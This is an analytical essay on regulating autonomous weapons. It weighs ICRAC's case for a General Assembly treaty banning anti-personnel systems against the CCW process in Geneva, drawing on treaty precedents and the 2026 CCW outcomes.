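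That system has prevented crashes by responding to a physical fact. A weapon's user must judge whether a person or building is a lawful target, so the example does not show that automation improves legal judgement. The two sides use different terms, but both reject pressing the button by reflex. They disagree about who sets the standard, because "appropriate" leaves the decision to each armed force.

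If ICRAC is right about automation bias, the bias would also weaken its proposed treaty's safeguards, which rely partly on supervisors who can stop an attack. Those supervisors would be prone to the same misplaced trust in machines. The argument better supports limits on area, duration and targets, which do not depend on anyone noticing an error in time.

### A tank and a person

ICRAC's moral argument is that a machine cannot recognise a human being as a bearer of rights, so a decision to kill must come from someone who can. Asaro developed it at the consultations in May 2025, arguing in the text ICRAC published that killing in war is justified only as a means of removing a threat. When a weapon targets a tank, it is aimed at the threat, and its user accepts that people inside may die. Targeting people requires a digital profile of a person, and destroying whoever matches it becomes the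 machine's goal. The weapon's designers have in effect authorised the killing in advance. Asaro concedes that one could legally treat infantry on foot as military by nature, like a tank.

A critic could reply that the tank's crew also die, and that no one has considered them as individuals either. Asaro makes this objection harder to answer by saying that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily". If so, the death of a tank crew in an autonomous attack is arbitrary too, and the permitted tier is hard to justify. The United States judges by results, arguing that if a new technology protects civilians better, using it is probably more ethical than refusing to.

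The ICRC has a separate legal argument for the same ban that can be tested, whereas no experiment can settle whether a profile violates dignity. Soldiers who surrender, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, are protected from attack, and their status can change within seconds. Sensor data on a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may closely resemble data on one about to fire. Even people disagree about the signs of surrender, since some states take a white flag as surrender and others only as a request to talk.

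At present the legal argument is the stronger case for the ban. There is also a precedent, since most states have prohibited mines that a person sets off, though there is no such ban on anti-vehicle mines. The legal argument would weaken if machines could reliably recognise surrender. Supporters of the ban would then have to rely mainly on dignity and on the danger that police or armed groups would misuse the weapons.

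### Existing law, precision and voluntary codes

According to the United Nations report, the British government told the Secretary-General that there is "no gap" in the law. In its view, international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever the technology, and states already have to review new weapons for legality. The United States also thinks that existing law provides the necessary framework, and wants states to clarify how it applies before deciding whether they need new rules.

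The ICRC partly agrees. It derives most of its proposals from existing law and thinks that a rigorous legal review should already produce many of the same limits. But states disagree about what the law requires, as the years of argument in Geneva have shown, and a treaty would give them one common answer. The ICRC also wants to go beyond existing law, and in its working paper it describes its proposed prohibitions and restrictions as additional to that law. The British objection is therefore stronger against a treaty that only restates current rules than against a ban on targeting people.

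Both governments also argue that autonomy could protect civilians. The United States says AI can combine data from several sensors, choose a more exact point of impact and give commanders time to wait for better information. If so, new restrictions might leave armies with older, less accurate weapons. ICRAC replies that precision is different from discrimination, since a weapon can accurately hit the wrong target. It adds that the heavy use of AI in recent wars suggests more civilian harm, and the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* likewise says that civilians have not fared better in the most technologically advanced conflicts.

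The evidence is poor on both sides. The United States describes what the technology can do but gives no figures comparing civilian deaths with and without it. ICRAC and the ICRC point to devastated places but cannot say how many people would have died if the same armies had fought without AI. ICRAC's main example is software that produces target lists, and findings about such software may not apply to a weapon that attacks a radar.

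Finally, ICRAC claims that codes of conduct and political declarations are too weak for such grave risks. The main example is the declaration on military AI that the United States launched in February 2023, which more than 50 states had endorsed by May 2024. It contains useful measures, such as testing and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. But the US State Department (2023) calls these guidelines that are not legally binding, so a government can ignore them without breaking the law.

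A treaty is stronger for the states that join it, but has no direct legal force over those that stay out. ICRAC's submission also does not address verification, and inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a weapon's software allows it to attack people. The ICRC replies that the CCW protocols and the treaty banning biological weapons also lack verification provisions. It reports that the number of mine victims has fallen vastly since the 1997 ban, but admits that mines have not been eliminated because military powers are reluctant to give them up. It considers early bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, the most successful. That precedent applies better to autonomous weapons that target people than to autonomous weapons in general, many of which have been in service for decades.

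## Would the General Assembly do better than the CCW?

In May 2024 ICRAC asked for a General Assembly forum with a remit as broad as the treaty it wanted. Such a forum would probably produce a stricter treaty than the CCW, and sooner, because no single state could block it. The United States and Russia would very likely refuse to join. In November 2026 the CCW's parties kept both countries in the talks by dropping the word "negotiate" from their new mandate and leaving open whether the result will be legally binding.

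### What ICRAC asked for

In its submission to the United Nations, ICRAC urged Guterres to "initiate a forum within the UN General Assembly". ICRAC wanted the forum to be able to include all states, cover "autonomy and automation in the use of all weapons", and deal with human rights as well as humanitarian law. It also wanted civil society, industry and technical experts to take part.

About a third of the UN's members do not belong to the CCW. They can attend its meetings as observers, but they have no say in decisions, and the parties can shut them out. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Politico's reporting that Russia kept observers including the European Union out of the November 2026 conference.

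The demand to cover all weapons is a response to the CCW's narrow remit. The CCW deals with conventional arms, so it doesn't cover nuclear command systems, and its experts discuss only lethal autonomous weapons. The text they agreed in September 2026 covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by an operator. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. Software that lists targets for officers to approve would therefore usually fall outside the text, although ICRAC wants a treaty to cover it.

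Human rights law matters because humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. If police used an armed robot at a demonstration, human rights law would govern the use of force, and it permits killing much more rarely than humanitarian law does. CCW delegates can mention this, but a CCW protocol is a poor place to regulate policing.

All of these reasons concern membership and scope. ICRAC's submission does not mention the CCW or the consensus rule, although that rule is the usual argument for leaving Geneva. Human Rights Watch came closer to that argument in its own submission, telling Guterres that the CCW "has run its course" and that states needed a forum that could "aim higher, move faster". ICRAC addressed its request to the Secretary-General, who can recommend a forum, but only member states can create one.

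ICRAC had not given up on the CCW talks in Geneva either. At the Assembly's consultations in May 2025, Asaro said ICRAC appreciated the experts' work and approvingly quoted a passage on human judgement from their draft.

### Victims and wreckage

At the same consultations, Matthew Breay Bolton, a disarmament scholar at Pace University in New York, spoke for ICRAC about helping victims and cleaning up polluted land and water, which he said the experts in Geneva had not yet discussed. He pointed out that weapons treaties have included such duties for almost three decades. He asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and how civilians injured by an autonomous drone would get medical care and see those responsible prosecuted.

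Bolton warned against copying a clause from an earlier treaty, because a poorly suited one could weaken duties that states already have under disability or human rights law. He did not propose a clause of his own. He conceded that there were few victims so far, since armed forces had not widely deployed the weapons. But he argued that some states and armed groups might stay outside any treaty and use them anyway.

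He offered the discussion as evidence of the forum's "potential value", though the evidence is modest. The Assembly's meeting let him raise a neglected subject, but the CCW also allows its parties to discuss it, and their 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war already provides for assistance to victims. The Geneva experts had left the subject out because they were still arguing about what the weapons are and which ones to restrict.

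### Three routes to a treaty

States could negotiate a protocol within the CCW, hold a conference that the Assembly sets up by vote, or meet as a group of willing governments outside both.

In the CCW, an objector can block a treaty at several stages, because the parties need consensus to open negotiations, to agree on a text and to adopt it. A group of willing governments can avoid this by negotiating separately, since the host can invite only those that already accept the aim. Canada launched a process of this kind in October 1996, after the CCW's parties had tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, after the parties had declined to start negotiations on a treaty against them.

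The Assembly falls between the CCW and a state-led conference. Every member can take part, including opponents, and a resolution convening a conference needs support from at most two-thirds of the states that vote yes or no. But majority voting does not automatically apply at the conference itself, so the sponsors also have to settle its rules. For the Arms Trade Treaty they accepted consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text on 28 March 2013. The sponsors took the text back to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote five days later. The conference on the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons allowed voting from the start and adopted the treaty that way.

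| Treaty | Route | Adoption | Major states outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Willing states, led by Canada | 18 September 1997, without a vote | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Willing states, led by Norway | 30 May 2008, without a vote, by 107 states | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Assembly conference under consensus, then an Assembly vote | 2 April 2013, by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | Russia and India; the United States signed but never ratified |
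| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Assembly conference able to vote | 7 July 2017, by 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | All nine nuclear-armed states |

Human Rights Watch told Guterres that processes outside the CCW can produce strong treaties "in 15 months or less". That holds for three of the four treaties. Canada's process took 14 months from its launch to the signing ceremony, Norway's took 15 months to reach an agreed text, and the nuclear treaty followed less than seven months after the Assembly's mandate. The Arms Trade Treaty took more than six years from the Assembly's first resolution on it, and entered into force on 24 December 2014 (ATT Secretariat, *Final Report*, 2026). Its sponsors also tried hardest to keep the big arms exporters involved. The other three seem to have moved quickly largely because their sponsors went ahead without the states that objected.

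Landmines were also easier to ban than autonomous weapons would be. By 1997 mines had injured and killed civilians for decades, and many armies could do without them. Bolton could point to few victims of autonomous weapons, which many governments expect to need.

### How much a vote can do

The First Committee's vote of 29 October 2026 shows that a few opponents have less power in the General Assembly than in the CCW. The committee voted 163 to 5 for a draft asking the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Any of them except North Korea, which is not a party to the CCW, could block the same request there. In the Assembly, 97 per cent of yes-or-no votes is far more than the two-thirds a resolution could need.

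A resolution to open negotiations in the Assembly itself would probably win fewer votes, because some of the 163 states want the talks to stay in Geneva. It could lose many votes and still pass. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene the conference on nuclear weapons, with 76 per cent of those voting yes or no in favour.

If the Assembly adopted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the same 163 votes to 5, it would not immediately bind any state. A vote settles a treaty's wording, but a state takes on the obligations only when it ratifies or otherwise joins. The nuclear treaty needed 50 ratifications to take effect, and the fiftieth came more than three years after 122 states had voted for it. The five states that objected to an autonomous weapons treaty could stay out permanently and keep building the weapons without breaching it, as could any state that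 voted for it but never joined.

A CCW protocol would also bind only the states that join it. In May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties belonged to its protocol on blinding lasers. Consensus in Geneva would mean that Russia and the United States had not blocked the text, which is some evidence that they could tolerate it, but each would still have to decide whether to join.

### Absent powers and divided law

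Japan made the main argument for the CCW in its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. It argued that, in a severe security environment, rules will be effective only if all the states concerned help to make them, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 adds that a treaty without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours.

Recent events support this worry. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They cited the military threat from Russia, which had never joined. A review paper of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) credits that treaty with a stronger norm against the weapons, but also lists slower accessions, a withdrawal, and continued use, transfer and production. A powerful state outside a treaty can weaken the commitment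 of states inside it. A treaty on autonomous weapons may be more vulnerable to this than the mine treaty, because a government that gives up the weapons could fear losing to a faster enemy.

A separate objection is that the rules could fragment. If the CCW and the Assembly each produced a text, the two might define the weapons differently, and allies fighting together could be under different rules. A coalition commander might be free to use a drone that another member's officers could not lawfully help to launch. Governments could also choose the less strict text.

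Landmines already have two sets of rules, and the result is less worrying than the objection implies. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids anti-personnel mines, while a CCW protocol only restricts them. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not join the ban but did join the protocol, so they still have some rules to follow. A second text is more dangerous when it permits what the first prohibits. In 2011 supporters of the cluster munitions treaty opposed a weaker CCW protocol for that reason, and the CCW parties dropped it.

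### What Geneva agreed in September 2026

The CCW's experts adopted their "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026, so Russia and the United States both accepted the text. It calls on states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, to limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and to ensure, where feasible, that people can stop or disable them. It also includes measures on biased data and automation bias, and affirms that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The two countries would probably not have agreed to as much in a conference they opposed.

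In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the agreement a significant diplomatic breakthrough but argues that the definition leaves key questions open. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be functionally integrated. The final version refers only to a weapon and components "operating together", which might include any networked sensor capable of contributing to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old and only avoided terms that delegations understood differently. This compromise secures agreement now by postponing the dispute to the negotiations.

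The text was weakest on what to forbid. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on the content of any prohibitions. A ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped despite broad support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) faults the report for understating the progress made, but accepts it as a sufficient basis for negotiations on a treaty and again urges the CCW's parties to open them, although the organisation had declared the CCW finished two years earlier.

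### The night of 20 November

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Secretary-General asked delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a message reported in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda that day. The parties never adopted the agenda or their rules of procedure, and continued informally.

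The United States wanted five more years of talks, with the first version of a non-binding text by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a third proposal, for a protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

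Løvold describes how the majority then made concessions without getting any in return. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

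The mandate the parties adopted requires the experts to draw up, again by consensus, an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Their report is due in 2028, with a recommendation on whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, as the United States wanted, starting on 1 March 2027, the date the majority wanted.

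The experts can now draft the instrument itself, not only its elements as before. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*). However, delegates had just removed the wording that would have required the experts to establish this.

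### Who would come to New York

Events in November weakened the case for the CCW more than those in September strengthened it. The CCW's main advantage is the chance of a treaty that the major military powers will join, but in 2026 the United States argued against any treaty, and Russia would not accept even a reference to negotiating one. If neither country changes its position by 2028, the CCW can produce a voluntary text at most. That text might still be useful, since the armed forces with the most advanced weapons could follow it. States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without giving up the voluntary text, unless Russia or the United States left the Geneva talks in protest.

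The effect of an Assembly treaty would depend heavily on whether countries such as Britain, France and Germany joined it. All three joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions but not the ban on nuclear weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists France and Germany among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join them. Stanciuc writes that a month later France was asking for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules along with the United States.

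These may have been compromises to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, in which case France and Germany might ask for more in a forum without a veto. They may also be what France and Germany actually want. The count of 98 states does not show which is true, and a vote in the Assembly to open negotiations would be better evidence.

ICRAC's own view of these events is harder to find. As of 23 June 2025, the newest statements in its published feed were the speeches by Asaro and Bolton of 13 May, more than a year before both the September text and the November mandate. Stop Killer Robots called that mandate "watered-down", but the criticism can't be attributed to ICRAC just because it belongs to the coalition. When ICRAC supported the coalition's submission on military AI in April 2025, it did so explicitly. The two have also asked for different forums. ICRAC asked in 2024 for a forum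 in the Assembly, whereas Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments before the November conference to support a mandate for a CCW protocol.
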